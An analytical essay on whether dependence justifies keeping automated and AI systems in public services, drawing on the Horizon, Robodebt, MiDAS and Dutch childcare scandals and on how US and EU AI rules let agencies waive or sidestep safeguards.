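The argument from necessity is strongest when a service has far too few staff through no fault of its own. Suppose a rural clinic takes chest X-rays of 1,000 people a year who may have tuberculosis. Fifty of them have the disease, and nobody in the district can read an X-ray. Software finds 35 of the 50 but also wrongly flags 100 healthy people, who then have to give a sample for a laboratory test. A good radiologist might do much better, but the clinic has none. If an official rejects the software because it misses 15 cases, all 50 will go undetected.

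Demanding the usual standard of proof can do harm here too. The clinic needs some evidence that the software finds sick people in its own district, but waiting three years for a large trial would leave untreated about 105 cases that the software could have found. A rough local check, followed by regular checks while the clinic uses the software, would serve patients better.

This defence depends on what happens to the 15 people the software misses. They are no worse off than before if the clinic tells them the test was unreliable and they should come back if the cough persists. If it tells them they are healthy, they could end up worse off, because they may ignore symptoms that would otherwise have sent them to a distant hospital.

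The strength of the argument also depends on what the system does to people. Suppose a benefits office has too few investigators and uses a model to look for fraud. The model flags 1,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent, and the office stops all 1,000 payments because it has nobody to check them. This saves the money the office would have paid on the 100 fraudulent claims, but 900 honest people lose their income. The fraud model's mistakes take away something people had, whereas the clinic software's mistakes mostly leave people without help they would not have had anyway. The office could avoid most of the damage by having staff check each claim before stopping a payment, but it bought the model because it lacked the staff to do that.

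Article 25 would rule out the office's plea even if the model were the only way to find fraud. A state may not protect its own essential interest by seriously damaging an essential interest of the state to which it owes the obligation. By analogy, an office cannot use its shortage of investigators to justify taking rent and food money from the people it exists to support.

Some would object even to the clinic's software, because it may remove the pressure on the health ministry to train radiologists, so that the district never gets one. Aid agencies have faced a similar choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jennifer Rubenstein's work on refugee camps in the Congo, where armed groups exploited the food and medicine that agencies brought. The agencies helped to prolong the violence by staying, but they would have abandoned suffering people if they had left. Rubenstein calls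 their hands "spattered" instead of dirty, because other people did much of the wrong.

The clinic should probably still use the software. Refusing it would harm this year's patients for the sake of a reform that might never come, and the ministry had failed to train radiologists long before the software existed. But the objection is a good reason for the clinic to keep reporting how many radiologists it lacks, and for the ministry not to count the district as served.

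### Who bears the cost

People who defend a system as necessary usually have its users in mind, but the staff it replaces also have a stake in the argument. The service managed without the system while those staff did the work, so the system became necessary only once managers dismissed them. The managers may still have been right, since a service can have good reasons to change how it works and nobody is entitled to the same job for life. But they have to defend the decision on grounds such as cost or quality, because the need for the system did not exist when they made it.

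Some philosophers would say that dependence might also harm the AI systems themselves. Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argue there is a realistic chance that some AI systems will soon have moral status, meaning that their treatment would matter for their own sake. Sebo compares the danger with factory farming, where people who profit from using animals have had a strong incentive to overlook their suffering. The worry is that an economy built on AI labour would give people a similar incentive, and would make any change very expensive by the time they took the question seriously. Sebo and Long therefore want AI companies to start assessing their systems now, though they do not claim that any present system has moral status.

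## Harmful systems that stayed in use

An organisation that depends on a system has a motive to overlook the harm the system causes. Inquiries, courts and auditors have examined in detail four cases that help show whether organisations act on that motive: the UK Post Office's accounting software, an Australian scheme to recover welfare payments, a Michigan program that looked for unemployment fraud, and the Dutch childcare benefits affair.

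Only the Dutch case involved machine learning, and people did much of the damage there without it. The other three systems followed rules that people wrote, and in two of them anyone who read the rule could have seen the error. The three are therefore weak evidence about how hard it is to find errors in AI, but better evidence about how organisations respond once someone points out an error, which probably depends less on the kind of software.

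### Horizon

In the UK, subpostmasters run local post offices, often inside their own shops. From about September 1999 the Post Office gave every branch an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by a company that became part of Fujitsu. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If the branch held less, the subpostmaster had to make up the difference from savings or future pay. Horizon had no button for disputing a figure, and a branch could not start its next trading period until the subpostmaster had declared the previous one complete.

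Some of the losses that Horizon showed were false. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that this could happen, and that subpostmasters began complaining almost as soon as they had the system. *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), a Court of Appeal judgment on 42 convictions, cites internal documents in which some Post Office staff blamed Horizon for discrepancies as early as November 2000. Fujitsu recorded in April 2001 that Royal Mail engineers had visited a branch and seen phantom transactions appear, but it concluded that the operators had made mistakes.

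In England and Wales the Post Office could bring criminal cases itself, so it was at once the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. The Inquiry estimates that courts across the UK convicted about 1,000 people on Horizon evidence. Thousands more paid for losses that had not happened, and some went bankrupt. Families have attributed 13 suicides to Horizon. The Inquiry could not establish the cause of those deaths but considers the link a real possibility.

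Staff had several chances to stop. In 2010 people from Fujitsu and the Post Office discussed a bug that was affecting about 40 branches, none of which had been told. Their note listed the risks of each way of dealing with the affected accounts, including that branches would learn Horizon could lose data. They also wrote that the bug itself could give branches "ammunition to blame Horizon for future discrepancies". That August a senior manager, Rod Ismay, considered whether to commission an independent review. He warned that the Post Office would have to disclose it in court, and that any sign of doubt about Horizon would halt all prosecutions and raise questions about past ones. The Post Office did not appoint outside investigators until 2012.

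In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, found that the Fujitsu engineer who vouched for Horizon in court had known of at least two bugs but had not mentioned them. On Clarke's advice, the Post Office set up a weekly call to collect known faults. Within weeks he heard that somebody had ordered staff to shred the minutes.

According to the Inquiry, the Post Office stopped prosecuting people on Horizon data that autumn, although the Court of Appeal says the Post Office's own prosecutions ended in about 2015. The Post Office kept insisting that the software was sound. When about 555 claimants sued, it spent more than £100 million fighting them, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. At the end of 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the first version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". In 2021, the Court of Appeal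 quashed 39 of the 42 convictions it reviewed. Lloyd reports in *Post Office scandal* that 14,000 people had received more than £1.7 billion in compensation by the end of September 2026.

Post offices still run on Horizon. LBC's *Post Office names Fujitsu's replacements to run scandal-hit Horizon system* reports that the Post Office has extended its contract with Fujitsu to the end of March 2027 and hired two other companies to take over the software and build a successor. Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026) reports that the Post Office again postponed signing the contract for new branch software in June 2026. The current version of Horizon dates from 2017, and the Inquiry doubts whether it is as much of an improvement as people had assumed.

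### Robodebt

From July 2015, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with their tax records. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by a financial regulator, says the aim was to recover overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. Recipients reported their income every fortnight, but the tax office held annual totals, so the scheme used *income averaging*, which spreads a person's income evenly over the year.

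Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job and claims benefits until the end of June. She correctly reports no income for those 13 fortnights. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000. Unless she can find her old payslips, the government treats her as owing it money.

In late 2014, before Robodebt started, government lawyers advised that using averages in this way did not fit the law on benefits. By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that oversight agencies held several inquiries and that a tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging. Each decision helped only the person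 who had appealed, and the method stayed in use for everyone else.

The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for a debt in November 2019, while facing a challenge in the Federal Court. In 2020 it cancelled all debts that relied on averaging and settled a class action. Counts of the people affected differ because they measure different things. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts raised against more than 400,000 people, while The New Daily (2023) reports A$750 million taken from 381,000. A later government, run by the rival party, referred to more than 500,000 victims in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

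If the debts had built up evenly, about two-thirds of them, or more than A$1.1 billion, would date from after the public criticism of 2016. They probably did not, so this is a rough estimate of what the delay cost.

### MiDAS

Michigan made nearly the same arithmetic mistake two years earlier. Its unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared claimants' reports with employers', sent claimants a questionnaire about any conflict, and could then automatically issue a finding of fraud. Where the agency had only an employer's quarterly wage total, it spread the total over every week of the quarter, so someone who worked for six weeks and then claimed benefits appeared to have worked all quarter. Some innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

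Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that 93% of those the state reviewed were wrong. That figure comes from one batch of cases, though people often quote it as the error rate of the whole system. In another batch, the agency had overturned 6,872 of 14,454 findings (47.5%) by May 2017, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of these reversals, the original finding had relied on averaged wages. The agency reversed such findings unless the employer could supply weekly figures, so some of the people it cleared for lack of proof may have broken the rules.

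Robert Charette reported the completed review's totals in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. The program had decided 40,195 cases alone, and 85% of those decisions were wrong. Staff had taken some part in another 22,589, of which 44% were wrong. The error rate was much lower when staff were involved, although they may also have handled different kinds of cases. It was still very high, and a person who applies the same faulty average as the program will get the same wrong answer.

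The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped letting the program decide fraud cases in August 2015. Local television had by then been reporting on false accusations for some months. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) describes a state audit that criticised how the agency explained its accusations. The agency did not finish reviewing its fraud cases until August 2017. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), published by the agency, put the refunds at more than $20.8 million.

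Like Horizon, MiDAS stayed in use after the scandal. In its responses to a later audit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) said that MiDAS could still rule on certain kinds of fraud in pandemic claims. The agency's director, Dale (2023), called the system antiquated and wrote that work on a $78 million replacement had begun the year before.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

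The Dutch tax authority pays parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and checks later whether they were entitled to it. For years it interpreted the law to mean that parents who could not document a small part of their own contribution had to repay the benefit for the whole year, often tens of thousands of euros. After widespread news coverage of a gang of Bulgarian fraudsters in 2013, politicians demanded tougher checks. Fraud teams stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the agency that arranged their childcare.

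The tax authority also used a model that learned from past cases to score applications for risk, and staff examined those with the highest scores. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and ruled this discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that these staff did not know why an application had scored high.

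In March 2017 one of the tax authority's own lawyers wrote that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the memo, and parliament learned of it only in 2020. The national ombudsman publicly reached much the same conclusion in August 2017. The all-or-nothing rule lasted until October 2019, when the country's highest administrative court, which had long upheld it, reversed its position. A parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

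It is hard to say how much of this harm the model caused. It influenced which parents came under suspicion, but people decided to treat missing paperwork as fraud, and judges allowed them to demand all the money back. The families in the ombudsman's report had come under suspicion through their childcare agency, without a risk score. Even with an accurate and unbiased model, some parents would have gone through the same ruinous process.

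### From warning to stop

The periods in the table run from the first recorded warning to the end of the practice that did most of the harm, which is not always when the software went out of use.

| System | Harmful practice | First documented warning | Practice stopped | Delay | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Prosecutions, from 2000 | November 2000 | Autumn 2013 | 13 years | About 1,000 convicted; 14,000 compensated |
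| Robodebt | Averaged debts, from July 2015 | Late 2014 | November 2019 | 5 years | More than 400,000 |
| Dutch affair | All-or-nothing repayment, from before 2013 | March 2017 | October 2019 | 2 years 7 months | Tens of thousands of parents |
| MiDAS | Automatic fraud findings, from late 2013 | Spring 2015 | August 2015 | About 4 months | About 44,000 wrong findings |

These delays are only roughly comparable. The first three warnings came from inside the organisation, whereas the MiDAS date is when early press reports appeared, and staff may well have raised concerns before then. The Post Office held subpostmasters liable for Horizon's figures until its court defeat in 2019, and counting to that date would make the Horizon delay 19 years. The Michigan agency's delay was shorter, but its program had already produced most of its false accusations, because a fast automated system can make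 as many accusations in 22 months as a prosecutor could in decades.

The warnings also differed in strength. A Post Office manager who read one complaint in 2000 had less reason to act than an Australian official whose lawyers had said that a scheme was unlawful. At the appeal, the Post Office's barristers argued that no large computer system is free of bugs, and that the company was entitled to believe Fujitsu's assurances that it had fixed them. That is a fair defence of a decision made in 2001, but a weaker one by 2010, when the Post Office's own staff were discussing how to keep a bug quiet.

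### What kept them going

A harmful system can stay in use even when no one depends on it. Robodebt survived five years of warnings, although the government could have stopped sending the letters on any day and every pensioner and jobseeker would still have received the usual payment. For Horizon, dependence is the obvious explanation. Branches could not opt out once they had the system, and if the Post Office had withdrawn it overnight, they would have had no way to close their accounts.

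Dependence also explains less about Horizon than it seems to. Branches needed software to do their accounts, but the Post Office could have kept it without treating those accounts as proof of theft. When it stopped prosecuting people, the same branches kept using the same software. The Michigan agency likewise kept MiDAS but stopped using it to make fraud decisions. Both organisations could therefore end the use that was hurting people without giving up the software they depended on.

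But dependence may have made the truth harder to admit. If Horizon's figures were unreliable in one branch, they were unreliable in all of them, and the Post Office had no other figures to use. In July 2010 a note about the prosecution of Rubina Shaheen, who ran a branch, described winning as "absolutely vital", because losing "could bring the whole of the Royal Mail system down". The company also feared legal claims, since by then it had sent people to prison on Horizon's evidence and admitting the fault would have allowed them to seek redress. The documents do not separate the fear of these claims from the fear of losing the system, and the people who wrote them may not have done so either.

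The wish to save money was the main reason Australia's Robodebt scheme stayed in use. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission, wrote in the preface to her report that officials had shown remarkably little interest in whether the scheme was legal and had gone to great lengths to oblige ministers who wanted savings (Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023). JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) quotes her as saying that people were "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". By the commission's figures, the scheme cost more to run and unwind than it saved.

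The Post Office also tried to save money on evidence. Fujitsu kept a record of every keystroke in every branch, which could have settled many disputes, but the contract limited how many times the Post Office could request it each year. When Seema Misra's lawyers asked for data in 2009, staff objected to the cost. After she was convicted, a senior Post Office lawyer hoped her case would deter others from "jumping on the Horizon bashing bandwagon".

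Horizon's errors stayed hidden mainly because people did not believe the software was at fault. Suppose that in one year 50 branches suffer a real theft and another 50 have a false shortfall. An investigator who assumes the software is right will record 100 thefts and no software errors. The next year he can cite those 100 thefts as evidence that a shortfall means theft. Horizon could have had any number of bugs and still kept a perfect record, because almost none of its failures were counted as failures.

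The Court of Appeal observed, in a passage quoted by Doughty Street Chambers, that each successful prosecution seemed to reinforce Horizon's reliability. When the Post Office's board asked about press criticism of Horizon in January 2012, it was told that the company had won every criminal case in which it had relied on the system's integrity. The Inquiry has since counted 50 to 60 people who were prosecuted and not convicted, though the Post Office may not have relied on Horizon's integrity in some of those cases. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone gave them reason to doubt it.

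Many of the convictions came from guilty pleas, and the Post Office influenced the terms of those pleas. It charged Josephine Hamilton with stealing from her branch, although its own investigator had found no evidence of theft. It agreed to drop the charge if she admitted false accounting, repaid £36,644 and did not blame Horizon. Lawyers would have told people in her position that a theft conviction would probably mean prison, while one for false accounting probably would not. Her plea then counted as further evidence that Horizon was reliable.

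In the welfare cases, people who could not produce old payslips or did not answer a questionnaire were presumed to be lying and owed the money by default, even if no official believed they had lied. The letters often went to people who had moved, were ill or were afraid of the agency, so failing to reply was weak evidence of guilt.

It is still not fully settled how far individuals at the Post Office knowingly lied. The Inquiry has concluded that a number of senior and junior employees knew, or should have known, that Horizon could produce false losses. Its detailed findings will come in five further volumes, which Williams said in July 2026 were still some months away (*Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, 2026).

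### Systems nobody remembers

These four cases became famous because they went on for so long and hurt so many people. Suppose 100 public bodies adopt harmful systems, 90 notice and stop within three months, and the other ten carry on for five years. Only those ten are likely to face a public inquiry. Someone who reads the inquiry reports will conclude that harmful systems last five years, when the average is under nine months. Lists of systems that governments have cancelled help correct this impression, though an agency that drops a bad tool has little reason to announce it.

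Counts of harmful systems could also be too low. Horizon's faults came to light because subpostmasters organised, sued and kept going for a decade, and because each of them could see a specific sum that was wrong. If a system moves some patients down a waiting list, nobody has a figure to dispute, so it could run for longer than Horizon and never be counted. The four cases show that organisations sometimes keep harmful systems for years after a warning, but we can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

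### Facial recognition and a liver test

British police forces use facial recognition software, which relies on machine learning, to compare pictures of suspects with millions of custody photographs in a national database. In December 2025 the Guardian and Liberty Investigates reported that police leaders had known since September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest the wrong person if the suspect was a woman, Black, or aged 40 or under. The leaders had responded by requiring a closer resemblance before the software reported a match, which greatly reduced the bias. But the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that they were losing leads. The leaders reversed the change a month later.

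The police could investigate crime without those extra matches, so this resembles Robodebt more than Horizon. Forces wanted to keep the benefit, and a different group of people bore the risk. The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't measure how much the police lost, because some of the missing matches would have been of innocent people. The bias is documented, but there was no count of people wrongly arrested as a result. The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm that showed no significant bias in tests.

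Google was quick to withdraw some search summaries written by a language model. At the start of January 2026 the Guardian reported that the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results gave misleading normal ranges for liver blood tests, which could convince someone with serious liver disease that they were well. Within about ten days Google had removed the summaries for the searches in question, although slightly different wordings still produced them. The decision was easy because the ordinary search results were still there underneath, and Google could admit that the summaries were wrong without reopening any past cases.

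## How law lets necessary systems skip the safeguards

A hospital or benefits office that withdraws an AI system may have no other way to do the work, so a law that orders it to stop using unproven AI has to allow for the people who would then go without care or money. Lawmakers usually do this by letting services avoid the safeguards. A service may get a waiver, which is official permission to operate without a required safeguard, or it may reclassify its system as one the rule doesn't cover. Lawmakers may also exempt systems already in use or delay the date when the duties begin.

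### What US agencies have to do

The main US federal rule is OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21. OMB is the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees how federal agencies are run. The rule covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, traffic control, decisions about benefits and the detection of benefit fraud. For each high-impact use, an agency must:

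- test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects how it will perform in real use
- write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and likely effects, have someone in the agency who did not help develop the system review it, and get an official to sign for the risk
- monitor the system for errors and harm while it is running
- train the staff who operate it
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits the damage
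- offer the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback, and take account of it

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these safeguards in place, and had to "safely discontinue" any use that did not comply. A rule like this would not have covered most of the scandals that inquiries have examined, including Horizon, Robodebt and MiDAS, because OMB's definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people.

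An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the safeguards for a particular system. Based on a risk assessment of that system, the officer must first conclude in writing that the safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate the decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days, and must certify every year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must publish a summary with its reasons.

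A legal exemption is fairly easy to defend when the safeguard itself would increase risk. If software has to shut a valve within a second to prevent an explosion, waiting for a person to approve the action could cause the explosion.

The "unacceptable impediment" ground is vaguer, since OMB defines neither "unacceptable" nor "critical", and it becomes easier to meet as an agency grows more dependent. Suppose two benefits offices have not finished testing the same software and would have to switch it off for a month to comply. One has kept enough practised staff that it would lose only 5% of its output, while the other let its staff go and would lose 60%. The second office has a much stronger case for a waiver, although it caused its own problem. Unlike international law, the memo does not rule out a necessity that the agency created itself. It also leaves the decision to an official whose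 job includes promoting AI.

A waiver has no end date. Each year the officer must certify that the waiver is still valid, but does not have to show that the agency has tried to make it unnecessary. The Biden administration's memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (OMB, 2024), had the same waiver test but offered a separate extension to agencies that needed more time. To get one, an agency had to explain why it could not comply, describe its precautions in the meantime and submit a plan for meeting every requirement. The extension lasted up to a year, and OMB would not renew it.

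The 2024 memo also required agencies, where practicable, to let people opt out of many AI-enabled decisions in favour of a human alternative. To offer that alternative, an agency has to keep some staff who can still do the work. The 2025 memo dropped the opt-out but kept human review for people who appeal.

### What agencies did

The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had met the April deadline. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes only one waiver in use. The Department of Energy had waived independent review of a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so the tool did not need a waiver.

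Agencies may have needed few waivers because they complied. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former soldiers, filled in all the compliance entries for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including software that helps to review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired another four or moved them back to pre-deployment. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. So the deadline probably led some agencies to check their systems or give them up. But the public entries are weak evidence that the systems are safe, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) includes multiple-choice questions on whether an agency has tested a system and reviewed it independently, but none about the results.

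Other agencies were late. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its own inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements. The tax agency has promised its missing impact assessments by November 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to ExecutiveGov. The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security had published no update and did not reply to FedScoop.

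Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* counts more than 50 high-impact uses, at various stages of deployment. The update also showed that the department's Immigration and Customs Enforcement agency (ICE) had been running a translation tool since June 2025, though the previous inventory listed it as not yet deployed. Officers use the tool in immigration interviews, where a wrong translation could affect whether someone may stay in the country.

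ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which rated from one to five how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. ICE had used the score since February 2019, so an agency can evidently give up a high-impact system it has used for seven years. FedScoop reports no official reason, and the safeguards may have played no part in the decision.

### Changing the label

An agency can avoid most of this work by deciding that a use is not high-impact. If the use is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact, an official now has to document the decision and notify the chief AI officer. Under the 2024 memo, the chief AI officer had to make the decision personally, base it on a documented risk assessment and report it to OMB within 30 days. OMB has therefore made it easier to reclassify a use but has not changed the test for a waiver. That may be another reason waivers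 are so rare.

Some relabelling is surely correct. The Department of Energy moved two Microsoft Copilot tools out of the high-impact category, and an assistant that drafts e-mails is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But whether relabelling is correct depends largely on how staff use the tool, as the VA's inspector general found when examining two chat tools between October 2025 and February 2026.

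The VA had not classed either tool as high-impact, and its AI leaders compared them to a search engine. But TechTarget's *OIG found limited coordination, oversight of VA's genAI tools* reports that 79 of the 135 prompts the inspector analysed were clinical, including 56 for drafting clinical notes. Staff had chosen to share these prompts, so they don't show how common clinical use was, and the VA had no means of measuring it. FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* adds that the VA could not identify which patient records the tools had helped to write, so it could not check them if it discovered a fault. The VA agreed to evaluate the tools as high-impact.

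*SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the Small Business Administration and its inspector disagreed over whether a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans was high-impact. Managers said it was not, although it could flag people's loans as fraudulent. The inspector seems to have the better argument, since OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes both loan decisions and the detection of fraud against government services. The agency had also left the pilot out of its public inventory.

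The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) classes two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact, and has deployed neither. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* reports shares of 23% at Homeland Security, 36% at Justice and 59% at Veterans Affairs. These differences don't prove that HHS has mislabelled its uses, because departments do different work and describe it differently. NASA, for example, reports one high-impact use out of 425. But HHS is a health department, and OMB's definition of high-impact AI specifically mentions effects on human health.

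HHS had put four uses in the equivalent categories in 2024, and none of them appears as high-impact in the 2025 inventory. One was a tool for reports about the safety of children who had left the care of its refugee office. The 2024 entry described software that would recommend which reports staff should deal with first. A very similar entry in 2025 refers only to extracting facts from the forms and checking that they are complete. If the software no longer ranks the reports, the lower label may be right. But hundreds of these reports arrive each day and the team that reads them is short-staffed, so a fact the software misses could still delay help for a child. The department's inspector general opened an audit of its AI governance in July 2026, according to *HHS OIG launches audit of department's AI governance framework* in Becker's Hospital Review.

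Agencies can also avoid the safeguards by relabelling a system as a pilot. A pilot is exempt if it is small and short, the chief AI officer approves it, and the agency applies the safeguards where practicable. ICE moved a licence-plate reader back to "pilot" in the July inventory, although Homeland Security said the tool had been operational since September 2025. The entries on its safeguards, which had all read "in progress", then disappeared. ICE may have scaled the tool back, but it gave no explanation. Customs and Border Protection similarly downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers and erased safeguard entries it had already completed.

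Staff shortages are the stated reason for some pilots. FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’* describes two such pilots in the HHS civil rights office, one of which uses ChatGPT to explain legal concepts and find patterns in court rulings. HHS had moved to dismiss thousands of employees over the previous year. If those cuts caused the shortage, the department contributed to its own need for AI, but the cause of a shortage doesn't affect whether a pilot is exempt.

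### One official at Homeland Security

The Department of Homeland Security put a new AI directive into effect in September 2026 and published it the following month. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports that the chief AI officer may now waive any requirement in the directive, including its bans, one of which covers improper large-scale surveillance and tracking of individuals. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that the officer can waive that ban without an independent review, notice to the public or Congress, or an expiry date.

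A waiver must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy, including M-25-21. The officer therefore presumably cannot use the directive to avoid M-25-21's annual certification and public summaries, but could waive the department's own bans where they go further than other rules. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal institute, expects that any competent officer could write a justification that explains away a conflict. Wilkinson reports no case of the officer using the power so far. But ICE signed a $125 million contract that September for services that could monitor a million people, so the department may soon have to decide how the ban applies.

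### Old systems and late deadlines in Europe

M-25-21 applies to both existing and new AI, but the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has looser rules for older systems. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that score people for credit or help decide on their benefits. Before selling such a system, the supplier must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most high-risk uses, the supplier can do this check itself, so a system can pass without independent verification.

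Under Article 46, a national authority can let a particular system into service before the check is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. The permission is temporary, and the supplier must complete the check without undue delay. In an emergency, police can start using a system and ask for permission during or after its use. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard everything the system produced.

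Article 111 is much more generous. As adopted, it exempts high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before 2 August 2026, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged, but for a private bank or insurer the exemption has no end date. The Act's bans still apply to old systems. The exemption reasonably spares suppliers who could not have designed for a law that didn't yet exist, but it also gives them a reason to leave an old system alone, since a redesign that fixed a serious weakness could bring it under the Act.

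The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported that an amending law in July 2026 postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards were not ready, and it is hard to blame a company for not following unfinished standards.

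The 16-month delay could permanently exempt some systems that the original timetable would have covered, because the Commission also proposed moving Article 111's cut-off to match the new deadline. Under that proposal, a bank that put a credit-scoring system into service in November 2027 could keep it outside the high-risk duties for as long as nobody significantly changed its design.

US agencies had also gained 16 months. The 2024 memo's deadline was 1 December 2024, and the memo that replaced it moved the deadline to 3 April 2026.

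### Keeping an exit temporary

The best argument for exits is that suddenly stopping a system can do more harm than running it without the safeguard. Suppose the imagined hospital, which could read only 280 of its 600 daily X-rays without its software, has never tested the software on its own patients. Suppose also that a test would reveal a fault that causes six misreadings a day. If the law made the hospital switch off the software until it had finished the test, 320 X-rays a day would go unread. The hospital should clearly keep the software running during the test.

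If the test takes four months, keeping the software on leads to about 500 misreadings over 83 working days. If a waiver lets the hospital put the test off indefinitely, keeping it on results in about 1,500 misreadings every year. The strong case for a waiver that lasts only until the test is done does not justify an indefinite one.

A law that allowed no waivers might also make agencies less honest. An agency that can neither comply nor stop using its system has a strong incentive to decide that the system was never high-impact. A waiver at least puts the problem on record, so more waivers would be an improvement if they came with fewer unexplained downgrades.

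The exits differ in how firmly they limit the exception:

| Exit | Reasons required | Who is told | End date | Duty to reach compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver under M-25-21 | Written risk assessment | OMB and the public | None, but yearly certification | None |
| Extension under the 2024 memo | Detailed justification | OMB | One year, no renewal | Plan for full compliance |
| Homeland Security waiver | Consistency with law and wider policy | No public notice, according to Bowman | None, according to Bowman | None reported |
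| EU Article 46 | Exceptional public need | The Commission and member states | Limited period | Complete the check |
| EU Article 111, private users | None | Nobody | None | None, unless the design changes |
| EU Article 111, public authorities | None | Nobody | August 2030 | Comply by that date |

Written reasons let someone else check whether a safeguard is impossible or only expensive, and publishing them gives the people affected a chance to object. An expiry date ends the exception unless the agency makes its case again. Under M-25-21, an officer must certify a waiver each year but can keep certifying the same one indefinitely.

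Even a firm expiry date may achieve little by itself. If the hospital has hired nobody when its waiver runs out, refusing to renew it would again leave hundreds of X-rays unread, so most officials would renew it. The hospital should therefore have to look for alternatives while the waiver lasts, as some environmental laws require of companies that still use a restricted chemical. None of the exits in the table includes that duty. The stricter ones commit an agency or supplier to completing the safeguards, which would make the software safer but leave the hospital just as dependent on it.

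A waiver for the hospital could exempt it from the local test only, leave the other safeguards in force and last six months. The hospital would publish the figures of 600 and 280 so that anyone could see how much of the service was at stake. To renew the waiver, it would have to report how far the test had got, how many radiologists it had tried to hire and what other software it had tried.

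## What outages and withdrawals reveal

Losing a system, by accident or by plan, is the most direct test of a claim that the system is necessary, because it shows what staff do without it. The imagined hospital would tell the public that it could read only 280 of its 600 daily X-rays without the software, but that figure is an estimate until the radiologists try. Managers can get such estimates badly wrong, as they did at the IT firm that dropped its accounting program.

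A short test can still mislead, because a service that copes for a day can fail within a month. Suppose that 200 of the 600 X-rays are urgent. On the first day without software, the radiologists read all 200 and 80 others, so the hospital can truthfully say that urgent care was not affected. But 320 X-rays are left unread, and the backlog grows by another 320 each day. If 5% of the waiting X-rays become urgent every day because patients get worse, then on the seventh working day the radiologists face 296 urgent X-rays and can read only 280.

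An accidental outage can also make dependence look worse than it is. Staff get no warning and may spend the first hours finding out what has broken, whereas a hospital with a year's notice could hire and train people. An outage therefore shows whether a service can survive the sudden loss of a system, but not whether it could manage without that system if it had time to prepare.

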